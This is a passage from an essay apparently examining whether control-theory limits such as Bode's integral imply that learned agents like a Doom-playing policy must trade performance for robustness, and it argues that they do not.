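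The design method can also introduce fragility. Doyle's fragile LQG controller was optimal for a cost function that did not include stability margins. Similarly, the Doom policy trained at a temperature of 0.1 scored nearly perfectly on the only measure used in training. Stronger optimizers should be better at finding solutions that score well but are fragile, unless the models also improve.

Bode's integral does not extend to decisions in general. Leong and Doyle call it a conserved quantity, and for a given linear plant it has the same value for every stabilizing controller that is itself stable, provided that the loop transfer function L has relative degree 2 or more. An unstable controller adds its own unstable poles to L, which raises the value. Emami-Naeini and de Roover trace such limits to the locations of a system's poles and zeros. A battle game has no poles or zeros, and its policies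 have no sensitivity function whose logarithm must integrate to a fixed value, so one policy can be better than another against every opponent.

A better model can therefore improve both performance and robustness. For the previous section's one-state regulator, halving the error bound cut the robust design's excess cost to about a quarter, both when the estimate was exact and in the worst case. Kieto's retrained model also made more accurate predictions and produced a stronger policy, though tests against a single opponent provide little evidence about robustness.

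Defenders of the broader claim can reply that real agents always have limited data. With a fixed dataset, guarding against more possible environments often lowers performance in the most likely one, as it did with the stronger penalties in Ni and colleagues' experiments. This is a good reason to expect tradeoffs in practice, but their size depends on the data and method and does not follow from Bode's integral.

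Predicting from control theory that a learned agent will be fragile requires identifying what limits its feedback loop, such as an unstable pole combined with a delay. A policy trained at a higher temperature survived more than five times as long in the same Doom game, so no such limit caused the original policy's failure. Real data also corrected the humanoid's model of the box, whereas no amount of data would lower the bound for a 1.5 m stick and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.
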